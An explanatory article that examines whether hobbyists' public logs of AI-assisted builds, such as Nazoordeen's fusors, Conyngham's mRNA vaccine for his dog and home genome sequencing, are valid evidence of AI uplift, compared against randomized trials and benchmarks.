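# Public Maker and Hobbyist Project Logs as Evidence of AI Uplift

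## What AI uplift means and why project logs might show it

AI uplift is how much more a person achieves with access to an AI system than the same person would achieve with other resources, such as the internet. The term comes up most often in research on the risks of AI. Researchers study whether chatbots, which run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language), let people do difficult or dangerous things they couldn't do before. AI companies' safety commitments address the same question. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and similar commitments by Anthropic and Google.

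Hobbyists post a great many project logs, which are their own public accounts of things they built with AI help. A log can be a thread, blog post, video, forum entry or code repository. Most describe electronics or other hardware, and some describe chemistry or biology done at home. Many builders say they could never have done the project without AI. If that is true, the log describes a case of uplift.

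### The definition, with a radio kit

When a beginner assembles a radio kit, the uplift from AI is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the beginner's outcome with AI and Y₀ is the same beginner's outcome with only the internet. Each outcome is 1 if the radio works and 0 if it doesn't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a "treatment effect" in the same way, as a difference between two states of the same unit, and notes that nobody can observe both states at once. A beginner who has built the radio with AI can no longer build a first radio without it. The missing outcome, what would have happened to the same project without AI, is called the counterfactual.

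Researchers get around this by comparing groups. In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), they randomly assign people to a group with the aid or a group without it, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. If 12 of 100 beginners finish the radio with AI and 10 of 100 finish without it, the risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 1.2, and the gain is two percentage points. Both figures are necessary because a rise from 50 finishers to 60 in groups of the same size also has a risk ratio of 1.2, but the gain is ten percentage points.

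If AI made nobody worse off, about ten of the 12 people who finished with AI would have finished without it. All 12 could truthfully post a photograph of a working radio and write that AI helped them at every step, but for those ten the uplift, measured by whether the radio works, would be zero. They may have finished faster or enjoyed it more, but those are different outcomes and need their own comparisons. The trial measures only the average effect, so it cannot show which two people finished because of AI.

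The trial supplies a denominator, the 100 people in each group who attempted the project, including those who failed or never posted. Twelve photographs on a forum don't show whether 100 people tried or 10,000 did. The example also treats its percentages as exact. A trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to distinguish a true rate of 12% from a true rate of 10% at the usual levels of statistical significance and power.

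Vaccaro and colleagues state uplift as a ratio throughout, dividing performance with AI by performance without it, so that they can compare tasks with different scoring systems. The ratio is undefined when nobody succeeds without AI, because the divisor is zero. They treat that case as a warning sign that the capability is new to the user. A hobbyist who writes "I could never have done this alone" is likewise claiming that Y₀ was zero. That claim is hard to establish even in a trial. If none of 100 people in the group without AI finishes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

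Studies of uplift also need to define "without AI". For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. One of them observed that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants, so any measured gain is relative to some earlier tool. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines now include AI output, so people in an internet-only group may get AI help without looking for it. Hobbyists usually compare what they can do now with what they could do a year ago, which mixes the effect of AI with a year of practice.

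The word "uplift" suggests improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the neutral term "treatment effect". AI can also leave a person's performance unchanged or make it worse. A builder who loses a weekend to a chatbot's bad advice has had negative uplift, and has less progress to post about.

### Benchmarks, planning exercises and hands-on trials

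The easiest tests to run involve no user. In a question benchmark, researchers put a fixed set of questions to a model and compare its score with that of human experts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models had passed both scores. A benchmark is quick to repeat on every new model. But a high score shows what a model can answer when an expert has framed the question, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Benchmark questions are also tidier than practical work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks with raw experimental data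 because older tests, which rely on images selected for scientific papers, may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images common in everyday lab work. Those tasks still measure the AI agent's performance, not that of a beginner using it.

In planning exercises, people write a plan for some piece of work, with or without AI, and graders mark it. In one such exercise, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the AI group's rate would be about 34%; if 50% had, it would be about 82%. The difference is large in both cases, but the exercise did not test whether participants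 could carry out the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge-based uplift, which an exercise on paper can reveal, from what it calls real uplift, in which an untrained person becomes able to carry out the task.

Measuring that requires giving beginners the equipment and watching them work. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals or other physical samples. Three of the five participants with AI completed a routine three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and staff stepped in when participants got stuck. The team concluded that small studies of this kind should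 aim to describe in detail what people do with the AI, rather than aim for statistical significance. Such a study would produce evidence rather similar to a very good project log.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial, followed 153 novices through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and found no significant difference in the main outcome between the groups with and without AI. The trial covered only part of the work a project involves. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so participants didn't have to find suppliers, set up a workspace or combine the separate tasks into one project. Participants also had to learn how to use the models, and a trial of novices measures that skill together with what the models can do. People interviewed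 by Paskov and colleagues described further problems with such trials: a company may change a model partway through without telling anyone, members of the group without AI may secretly use it, and participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations affect the results.

### Why anyone looks to public logs

Hands-on trials are slow. In a February 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the 153-person trial, wrote that it cost $1.9 million, took a team of four more than a year, and was still running when four new frontier models (the most capable of their day) came out. The last session took place in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the AI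 and reported that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held those participants back.

Righetti sees a shortage of talent, especially people who can run the operation well, as a bigger obstacle than money. In the same METR post, he puts the cost of one leading biology benchmark at about $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million. He would like to see such trials about twice a year. Uplift studies of software work can be far cheaper. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing a new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000. However, software studies are starting to run short of developers willing to work without AI. *Cyborg evals* quotes a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of developers in one study said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

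By comparison, project logs have clear advantages. They appear within days of a new model's release, and a researcher only has to read them. They cover whole projects, including buying supplies, improvising a workspace and spending evenings tracking down a fault. The 153-person trial left these parts out. The builders chose their own projects and care how they turn out. They also have time to get good at elicitation, which means getting the most useful help a model can give. In the trial, by contrast, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to look at.

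Project logs vary widely in format, but most give the goal, the parts, some photographs and the result. A builder writes for other builders, who want to see the project work and perhaps make their own, and has no reason to record what a researcher would need to estimate uplift. The gaps are clear when the logs are compared with the data Hong and colleagues collected.

| | Typical project log | 153-person trial |
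|---|---|---|
| Result | Photographs or video, and the builder's word that it works | Fixed criteria, with assessors who did not know who had AI |
| Failed attempts | A few, if they make a good story | A count of attempts at each task |
| Conversations with the AI | A screenshot or a favourite exchange | Full chat logs and search histories |
| Help from other people | Seldom complete | Messaging blocked, forums read-only |
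| Earlier skill | A phrase such as "total beginner" | A survey of earlier experience |
| People who gave up | Absent | 25 early leavers and poor attenders, all counted as not finishing |

The lack of transcripts may be the most serious problem, because without them a reader cannot tell which decisions came from the AI and which from the builder. Even trial organisers with full records can miscount. The original scoring of the 153-person trial recorded four people in the AI group as failing a step that could be completed entirely at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and raised the figure to 27. An outsider who has only a few photographs and a note thanking a chatbot should therefore be cautious about saying what the AI contributed.

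*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out a scale on which studies without random assignment can describe what happened or report correlations. Such findings can prompt a trial, but they cannot establish that AI access caused the outcome. A single project log is at the descriptive end of the scale because it records one person's claim to have built something with a particular tool.

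Physical projects raise another difficulty because they depend on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people usually gain by practice or by watching others. A chatbot can explain how to solder a joint, but the beginner still has to learn what a good joint looks like and how long to hold the iron. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes laboratory biology as closer to plumbing or surgery, a trade in which people improve by failing repeatedly beside someone who has done it for years.

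People disagree about how to use these logs. Some would count the builds, arguing that if enough self-described beginners finish projects that beginners seldom used to finish, the total is evidence of uplift even if the individual accounts are flawed. Others would trust controlled trials instead, because success stories, however many, cannot supply the missing comparison group. A third view treats logs like medical case reports, which are structured accounts of a single patient that raise a question without claiming to settle it. On this view, a log is useful if someone goes back to the builder, asks for the transcripts and the failures, and checks the account.

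## What people report having built with AI

In August 2024, Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a 20-year-old mathematics student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, posted the best-known of these logs as a thread on X. He wrote that he had built a nuclear fusor in his bedroom "with zero hardware experience" and that the secret was Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

A fusor is a tabletop device that can fuse small amounts of hydrogen. It always consumes more energy than it releases, so students and hobbyists build fusors to learn about high voltage and vacuum, not to generate power. The builder pumps almost all the air out of a chamber, and an electric field then pulls charged atoms towards the centre, where a few may collide hard enough to fuse. The thin gas starts to glow long before any atoms fuse. This glow is plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost electrons. Hobbyists call a machine that produces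 only plasma a "demo fusor". Fusion requires deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and much more violent collisions, and the evidence that it has happened is neutrons, which are invisible.

### The first fusor, August 2024

Nazoordeen built the first device during a summer in San Francisco. Orwig, in *A 20 year-old built a nuclear fusion prototype in his home*, written for Business Insider, reports that it took four weeks and cost about $2,000. Nazoordeen's own post gave the time as "a couple weeks". According to the technology site TechSpot's week-by-week account of the thread, he spent the first week finding parts and the second assembling the main chamber. By the third he had the machine in his bedroom, and then he had to find a series of tiny leaks, which he called "by far the most annoying part of this project". One component delayed him until he had called shops all over the city and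 taken an Uber to a supplier an hour away. The device ran the same day. Both articles made clear that it produced plasma but no fusion.

The claim of "zero hardware experience" is harder to accept. Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor*, a January 2025 profile by the journalist Ashlee Vance, mentions that Nazoordeen had built greenhouses as a teenager before he dropped hardware for software. In mid-2024 he helped another attendee build A-frame houses at a month-long gathering of technology enthusiasts in Northern California. He told Vance that this was his first real experience of sawing things, and that "everything I learned there ended up being directly used with the fusor". His speaker biography for the conference talk *From Science Fiction to Garage Science* lists large hydroponic greenhouses in Sri Lanka and work at a quantum computing company.

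However, Nazoordeen told Orwig that he had never worked on an electrical project, and nothing in these accounts suggests he knew anything about vacuum systems. So he had some general building experience but was a novice at the two things that make a fusor difficult. Carlos Paz-Soldan, a Columbia University physicist who wasn't involved in the project, told Orwig that Nazoordeen was "very capable" and that the average student could not have done it.

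He also had a lot of help from people. Olivia Li, an engineer who had built a fusor in a New York apartment the year before, told him about Fusor.net, a forum where hobbyists share knowledge about the device. According to Core Memory, he then contacted dozens of people who had tried to build one, and they sent him advice and warnings, including that the machine could kill him. Friends and roommates helped, he travelled across the city to question experts in person, and TechSpot also mentions engineers on his campus. Li later wrote that many people had told her they were excited about building a fusor, but he was the only one who had done it. She didn't say how many people that was, and the case offers no better evidence of how many were interested but never built one.

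Claude at first declined to help and later did. Nazoordeen gave it all his data sheets and credits it with a good deal of the work. In the most specific example, he told Orwig that he would ask Claude whether he should do some particular dumb thing with the mains supply, and it would tell him absolutely not. If the advice did keep him from electrocuting himself, that is a real benefit that a photograph of a glowing chamber would not show. But a cautious friend or a forum regular might have told him the same, and several people were already warning him about the voltage.

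Vance was more struck by how Nazoordeen used a computer than by the fusor. Nazoordeen read books alongside a chatbot, recorded his meetings so that he could question an AI about them, and moved between tools with a fluency that Vance found alarming. This matters when generalising from the case, because Nazoordeen was a beginner in electronics but close to an expert at eliciting help from AI, which many participants in the 153-person trial were not.

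### The second fusor, and whether it made neutrons

Nazoordeen told Orwig that he next wanted to build a device that could really fuse atoms, and guessed it would cost $10,000. In January 2025 he announced that he had done it for $3,000. TweakTown's *This man just achieved nuclear fusion on his kitchen bench* quotes the new thread, in which he describes the 2024 machine as "nowhere near capable" of fusion. He had spent "many weeks" gathering parts for the new one and less than two days assembling it.

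Zafar breaks those two days down in *Man Allegedly Achieves Nuclear Fusion At Home In $3,000*. Nazoordeen and a friend worked for six hours, then a second friend joined them for another six. The next twelve hours went to finding a part, debugging, dealing with a burnt-out sensor and resting. The reported fusion came in the three hours after that, for a total of 27 hours. Vance says the accompanying livestream lasted 36 hours. "Built in two days" leaves out the weeks of shopping and the first fusor, which served as a month's practice. Keeping the price low also took some ingenuity, since Nazoordeen estimates that the same machine would have cost about $15,000 with equipment that is easy to buy.

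The January thread also has the clearest description of what the AI did. The builder "primarily relied" on a large Claude project, a store of documents that the model can consult, which he had filled with forum documentation, transcripts of his calls and e-mail threads. He used it for debugging, for safety and for following instructions he did not understand, and used OpenAI's o1 pro for complicated assembly and wiring. Much of what Claude told him had therefore come from other hobbyists. Claude's contribution may have been to find the right advice when he needed it and put it in terms he could use. That could help a beginner with many forum posts to sort through a lot, but it differs from supplying the knowledge, and the thread doesn't show how often Claude did each.

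Nobody outside the project has confirmed, in any of the published accounts, that the second machine produced neutrons. The thread lists a neutron detector among the equipment, but neither TweakTown nor Zafar gives a reading from it, and Zafar's headline includes the word "allegedly". Core Memory reports only that Nazoordeen "tried to offer up some proof" on the livestream. The claim is plausible, since amateurs have been fusing deuterium at home since 1999, some of them while still at school, but it rests on the builder's word and the livestream.

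Nazoordeen had already made one unreliable claim on this point. The abstract for his talk on 9 October 2024 mentioned "lessons learned from achieving fusion", but the only fusor he had reported by then was one he later called nowhere near capable of it. He may have written the abstract carelessly or meant the phrase loosely, but the discrepancy is a reason to want a number from the detector.

Fusor hobbyists have their own procedure for cases like this. Richard Hull, who keeps the membership lists at Fusor.net, runs a Plasma Club and a Neutron Club. He tightened the Plasma Club's rules in 2020 to keep out the "dabbler with a glow in a jar". To join the Neutron Club, a builder must post a detector reading or other physical evidence of neutrons, a picture of the detection equipment beside the fusor, and a full description of the run, with data. Existing members can then cross-examine the applicant.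 None of the press coverage mentions an application from Nazoordeen.

Two people on Hull's lists later checked a fusor, one remotely and one in person. *First in fusion* (Gibson, 2026), an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how Aidan McMillan, a schoolboy in Dallas, spent four years working on a fusor at a makerspace under adult supervision. When he believed that it was producing neutrons, his mother wrote to ask the laboratory whether anyone there could verify it. Robert Dwyer, a researcher who had built a fusor as a teenager, watched the test remotely. Carl Willis, a nuclear engineering professor, travelled to Dallas with his own detector and measured at least 150,000 neutrons a second. McMillan explained that neutrons, not the purple glow, show that a fusor works. The article does not mention AI.

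Much of the press coverage of Nazoordeen blurred this difference. The Brighter Side of News ran the headline *Student just built a working fusion reactor for less than $2,000* about the 2024 machine, which did not achieve fusion. TweakTown calls the second project "entirely assisted by AI" but then quotes Nazoordeen crediting forums, calls and e-mails. It also describes the fusor as a device for splitting atoms, which is fission. A reader going by the headlines would count two AI-assisted fusion reactors, but neither is confirmed.

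### A cancer vaccine for a dog

Paul Conyngham, a technology entrepreneur in Sydney, used several AI systems to help design a vaccine for his dog Rosie, who had mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. Surgery and chemotherapy had failed. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy, which uses the body's immune system against the tumour, and directed him to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales (UNSW).

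Conyngham's prior experience raises the same problem as Nazoordeen's. 新智元's *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, introduces him as a man with no professional background but later credits him with 17 years in machine learning. Fortune describes him as an electrical and computing engineer who co-founded a technology company and was a director of Australia's Data Science and AI Association. He had no training in biology or medicine, but the part of the project he did himself was mostly data analysis, in which he was experienced.

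POZ, a health magazine, reports that he first used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to model a protein that drives this cancer, and identified a drug that might act on it. The manufacturer would not supply the drug for a dog, so he turned to an mRNA vaccine. The vaccine carries genetic instructions for fragments of the tumour's altered proteins, so that the immune system learns to attack cells that have them.

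Professionals did all the physical work on Rosie's vaccine, as Roberts describes in *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer* (The Scientist). Conyngham paid UNSW several thousand Australian dollars to sequence the tumour's DNA. He used ChatGPT to look for altered proteins that would make good targets and AlphaFold to predict their shapes, and then chose which parts to use. Pall Thordarson's team at the UNSW RNA Institute, which had already made hundreds of therapeutic mRNA molecules, produced the vaccine from his design within two months. Meanwhile, Conyngham worked through a long ethics application. Rosie's veterinarian at the University of Queensland gave the injection.

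Conyngham may not have done even the analysis alone. Bioplatforms Australia, which supports the sequencing centre, credits the centre with the "mutation analysis" as well as the sequencing in *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026). That analysis could have come before the choice of targets, in which case the two accounts agree. Accounts differ more clearly on which AI he used. Conyngham told an Australian television programme that ChatGPT helped throughout, while POZ reports that he designed the final version with xAI's chatbot Grok.

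Thordarson's testimony makes this case better documented than most. He is an expert who received the design, and he told Roberts that someone without any background in biology, medicine or chemistry had produced it. He also has some stake in the story, because his institute made the vaccine. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, quoted Conyngham as making a larger claim, that chatbots gave him "the power of a research institute". But Conyngham also had the use of two actual research centres, and without them his design would not have been made into a vaccine.

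It is harder to tell whether the vaccine worked. After the first injection in December 2025, Rosie's large leg tumour shrank by between half and three-quarters, according to 新智元. Conyngham said that within a month she had gone from limited mobility to jumping a fence after a rabbit. POZ, however, reports that one tumour halved in size and another large one did not respond. Rosie was also receiving a checkpoint inhibitor, an established type of drug that stops tumours from switching off the immune attack. Egan Peltan, a critic quoted in The Decoder, argues that there is no evidence the AI-assisted work did anything for her cancer. Thordarson accepts that it is difficult to tell which treatment had the greater effect.

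Steven Lin, a cancer specialist at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, told Roberts that the injection could have helped Rosie even if the targets that Conyngham and ChatGPT picked made no difference. Lin and his collaborators had found that ordinary mRNA Covid-19 vaccines, which have nothing to do with cancer, can make tumours more sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors. He thinks a personalised vaccine might still work better, and would like to see a bigger study. Whether the targets mattered is the central question for uplift, because choosing them was the AI's main contribution. A shrinking tumour is evidence for that contribution only if the checkpoint inhibitor doesn't account for the shrinkage and an off-the-shelf vaccine would not have worked as well.

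Her survival doesn't show whether the vaccine worked either. Veterinarians had given her months to live. If they said so when they diagnosed her in 2024, as 新智元 reports, she had probably outlived their estimate before she got the vaccine.

Rosie died in August 2026. Conyngham said that he had been unable to get the next vaccine made in time, and 新智元 takes this to mean that production was too slow and that the vaccine itself had worked. Her death can't show that the vaccine worked, because if it had done little, the tumour would also be expected to outgrow it before the next one was ready.

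By then Conyngham had turned the project into a business. Gamgee's *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026) announced the company, which offers personalised cancer treatment for dogs, so he now has a financial interest in how people remember Rosie's case. PYMNTS's *One Dog’s Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026) reports him saying that Gamgee is running clinical trials in Australia. If those trials compare vaccinated dogs with similar dogs on the standard drugs alone, they could show whether the vaccine helps, which one dog's case could not. They would not show how much of the design a chatbot had contributed.

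### Reading a genome at home

In at least one home biology project, the builder also did the physical work. Tom's Hardware's *Biohacker claims to have sequenced their own genome at the kitchen table* covers a blogger who used a $3,200 sequencer, a powerful desktop computer and Claude to look into a family history of autoimmune disease. The blogger estimates that each run costs about $1,100, concedes that a kitchen test has limits, and says they intend no medical advice. The word "claims" in the headline seems right. This would be one of the easier projects to check, because a commercial laboratory could sequence the same person and anyone could then compare the two results.

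A similar attempt went badly. In *How to sequence your DNA for <$2k*, Langenkamp describes following the instructions in a manufacturer's kit with at least one companion. A hardware error ended the first of their two runs. Together the runs yielded about a billion letters of DNA, a quarter of which was not human. A human genome has roughly three billion letters. Langenkamp put the coverage at about 13% and called the results "basically useless for analysis". Professional sequencing usually reads each position around 30 times. The title mentions the project's low cost and not AI, but the project shows that a reader can't judge whether sequencing worked from the claim "I sequenced my genome" and a photograph of the device plugged into a laptop.

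Langenkamp's description also shows that the phrase "with AI" is ambiguous. As far as he could tell, the software that came with the sequencer used a neural network to turn electrical signals into letters. Anyone who runs the device gets that help, even if they have never used a chatbot. Rosie's case similarly involved both AlphaFold, a specialist scientific program, and ChatGPT, a general assistant. Studies of uplift mostly measure what chatbots add, but a maker who credits "AI" for a result in a log may be referring to several quite different tools.

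Some people never log what they build. In the San Francisco house where Nazoordeen worked, Vance found a homemade device for recording brain activity, which a resident had been testing on guests for weeks. The device appears in the Core Memory profile only because Vance had come to see the fusor.

The table compares the AI-assisted builds, with McMillan's fusor added as a project whose result outsiders did measure.

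| Project | Claimed experience | Human help | Role of the AI | Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazoordeen's first fusor, August 2024 | "Zero hardware experience"; had built greenhouses and helped build houses | Dozens of hobbyists, experts, friends | Help with data sheets; safety advice | Plasma, no fusion | A journalist saw it run |
| Nazoordeen's second fusor, January 2025 | One earlier fusor | Two friends; forum documents, calls, e-mails | Debugging, safety, wiring | Builder reports fusion | No outside check reported |
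| Conyngham's vaccine for Rosie, December 2025 | None in biology or medicine; 17 years in machine learning | Two UNSW research centres, a veterinarian | Suggested immunotherapy; helped choose targets | Some tumours shrank, alongside another drug; Rosie died in August 2026 | Scientists on the project; no controlled comparison |
| Kitchen-table genome | A "tinkerer" | None reported | Claude, among other tools | Builder reports a sequenced genome | No outside check reported |
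| McMillan's fusor, for comparison | A child who taught himself the physics | Adult supervisors, people at a makerspace | None reported | At least 150,000 neutrons a second | A professor with his own detector |

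## The case for counting public builds as evidence

People have drawn conclusions from these logs despite their gaps. Ashlee Vance went to see the first fusor partly because, according to the Core Memory profile, it "seemed to say something about AI technology". The project seemed significant to Vance because a complete novice had built a fairly complex machine with AI as his main guide. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, treated Rosie's vaccine as a sign that "the world is going to get very weird, very soon", and told his followers to expect more stories like it. *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke...* (Ma, 2026) quotes Shumer and also reports that Pall Thordarson, whose institute made the vaccine, thinks the case shows that technology can "democratize" the design of cancer vaccines.

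Some biosecurity researchers also argue from individual cases. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes the common assumption that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. Its evidence includes cases of people who carried out complex technical tasks without formal expertise.

Vance, Shumer and Thordarson each started from a single project and didn't try to combine evidence from many. Their remarks are also short, so most of what follows reconstructs the best argument someone with their outlook could make.

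### One success shows that something is possible

Vance and Shumer both seem to rely on an argument from possibility, though neither spells it out:

1. Someone with no training in a kind of work completed a project of that kind with AI.
2. The same person would have failed without AI.
3. So AI can make the difference between failure and success for at least some untrained people.

If the premises are true, the conclusion holds whatever the average effect is. Suppose AI enables one beginner in 1,000 to finish a project and changes nothing for the other 999. The completion rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, far too little for a trial of ordinary size to detect. The AI group in the 153-person trial had 77 members, and a random group of that size would have about a 93% chance of including nobody who benefited. Yet if a million beginners tried the project, AI would enable 1,000 of them to finish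 it.

The argument also gives a reason to count logs instead of picking the best one. One genuine case is enough, and a reader who doubts each log may still find it hard to believe that all of them are wrong. If each of 30 logs had an independent 10% chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one was genuine would be about 96%. No named person makes this version of the argument, and it fails if the logs share a flaw, such as builders habitually crediting the chatbot with advice they could have found on a forum.

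Brent and McKelvey's use of cases is sound against the claim that nobody can do a certain kind of work without hands-on training, because one untrained person who did it is enough to refute that claim. But one of their main cases dates from 2011, more than a decade before people had capable chatbots. In the terms of the radio kit example, Y₀ was already 1 for that person. The case suggests that a determined reader can get a long way with written instructions, which is worrying but is not evidence of uplift from AI. Brent and McKelvey make the link to AI separately, by questioning three models from 2024 and judging that the models could put the necessary steps into words.

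For project logs, the second premise carries the weight. A photograph of a finished build supports only the first.

### Logs cover the whole project

Because their trial left out parts of a real project, Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to conclude that participants could set up a working laboratory, or carry out a complete project, without further expertise or resources. An advocate of project logs could build on that warning as follows:

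1. A real project includes finding suppliers, setting up a workspace and fitting the pieces together.
2. The largest wet-lab trial left out most of this work, and project logs include it.
3. AI gives substantial help with this work.
4. So logs contain evidence of uplift that the trial could not have picked up.

The trial was artificial in other ways too. Participants chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, which tested whether they knew what they needed but not whether they could buy it. The organisers prohibited them from studying the subject at home and from asking anyone outside for help, and Nazoordeen did a lot of both. If AI is most useful to people who can show its answers to an expert and then bring the expert's objections back to it, a trial that prohibits outside help will miss some of its value.

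Whole projects also matter because small gains at each step can compound. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that the chance of completing all the core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. If a beginner has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project without AI and a 90% chance with it, the chance of finishing the project rises from about 11% to about 35%. A study of any single step would find a risk ratio of only 1.125, compared with about 3.2 for the whole project.

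The same arithmetic shows how one difficult step can limit the benefit. If AI doesn't help with one of the ten steps, perhaps a delicate manual one, and beginners get through it only 5% of the time, AI raises the chance of finishing from about 0.7% to 1.9%. The risk ratio is still close to 3, but almost everyone fails with or without AI.

The existing logs offer some support for the third premise. ChatGPT directed Conyngham to the genomics centre that sequenced Rosie's tumour, and the trial excluded this kind of search for the right people to approach. Nazoordeen's log supports the argument less, because Claude plays no part in his account of finding his most troublesome component. The realism argument depends on AI having contributed to the stages that trials omit, and a log can describe those stages at length without showing that AI helped with them.

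### Builders may use AI better than trial participants

Righetti notes in the METR post that many participants in trials like his may be slow to learn how to make the best use of AI. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and by then a trial may have ended. Applied to project logs, which Righetti does not discuss in that passage, his point leads to this argument:

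1. What people get out of AI depends on their skill with it, the effort they put in and the model they use.
2. Builders who choose their own projects tend to have more skill, more motivation and newer models than trial participants.
3. So trials underestimate what AI adds for people like these builders.

The trial's records make the second premise plausible. Participants had four hours of training in using AI. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models at all. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have got them better advice. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the last session. Participants were also paid by the hour to pursue someone else's goal. Hong and colleagues accept that the study "may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve".

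Persistence is a less clear advantage. Active Site blames the low completion rates partly on a compressed timeframe, but each participant had 156 hours, roughly four weeks of full-time work. Nazoordeen's first fusor took four weeks. McMillan is the only builder in the earlier table who persisted for years, and the account of his fusor mentions no AI.

Evidence conflicts on whether using AI more leads to more success. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with a chatbot could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and those who interacted with it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues did not find the same pattern in the trial's cell-culture task, where enough people succeeded for a comparison. Heavier users had somewhat higher odds of success (odds ratio 1.39), but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. The odds ratio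 for the number of images uploaded was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. These intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a useful benefit or none. The Institute's positive finding may also have another explanation, since persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments. Righetti suspects that researchers will need more data to know whether uploading images helps.

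*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes it harder to attribute everything to poor use of AI. In this study of computer-based biology tasks, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their mean score on one coding task rose from 0.167 to 0.778. So novices can benefit a lot from these models when the work is done on a computer. The result applies fairly well to Conyngham, whose own part of the vaccine project was data analysis. It applies less to the fusor, because Nazoordeen had to find leaks and wire up a high-voltage supply.

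Software development provides the clearest evidence that a trial can underestimate the effect of AI. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with experienced open-source developers, who submitted tasks from their own projects for random assignment to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". In METR's first trial, AI had made tasks take 19% longer. In the second, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning developers and 4% less for the 47 new ones, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because some of the keenest AI users refused to take part and others did not submit the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of their "AI disallowed" tasks.

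How far this applies to the biology trial is uncertain. The organisers set the tasks, so participants could not hold back the ones best suited to AI. But participants did have to accept random assignment, and someone eager to try a project with a chatbot had little reason to join a study with an even chance of not being allowed to use one. METR also notes that some developers report very large speedups, but that its earlier study showed such estimates can be quite unreliable. This is a reason for caution about logs, because a builder's statement that AI made a project possible is the same kind of estimate.

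Righetti himself thinks nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effects of AI in biology. He considers underestimation an important possibility for safety testing, but he also thinks his trial's result points to a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. Anyone who concludes from this uncertainty that trials underestimate uplift for builders has to assume that the builders succeed because they use AI well. They may simply be able and stubborn people who would also have done well with a search engine.

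### The most capable users may matter more than the average

No single author makes the fourth argument about project logs, but several hold parts of it:

1. The risk from AI depends mainly on what the most capable and determined users can do with it.
2. An average effect can be small even when the effect on those users is large.
3. People who complete and publish ambitious projects are unusually capable and determined.
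4. So their logs are better evidence about the risk than a trial's average is.

Brent and McKelvey come close to the first premise in the version of their paper that RAND, an American policy research organisation, published in December 2025. They conclude that existing models can guide "motivated users", and they criticise benchmarks for overlooking what AI adds for people who already have skills. Hong and colleagues similarly caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. METR regrets that its software trial is probably missing the most active adopters of AI, "who may be of most interest", although the trial is about productivity, not misuse.

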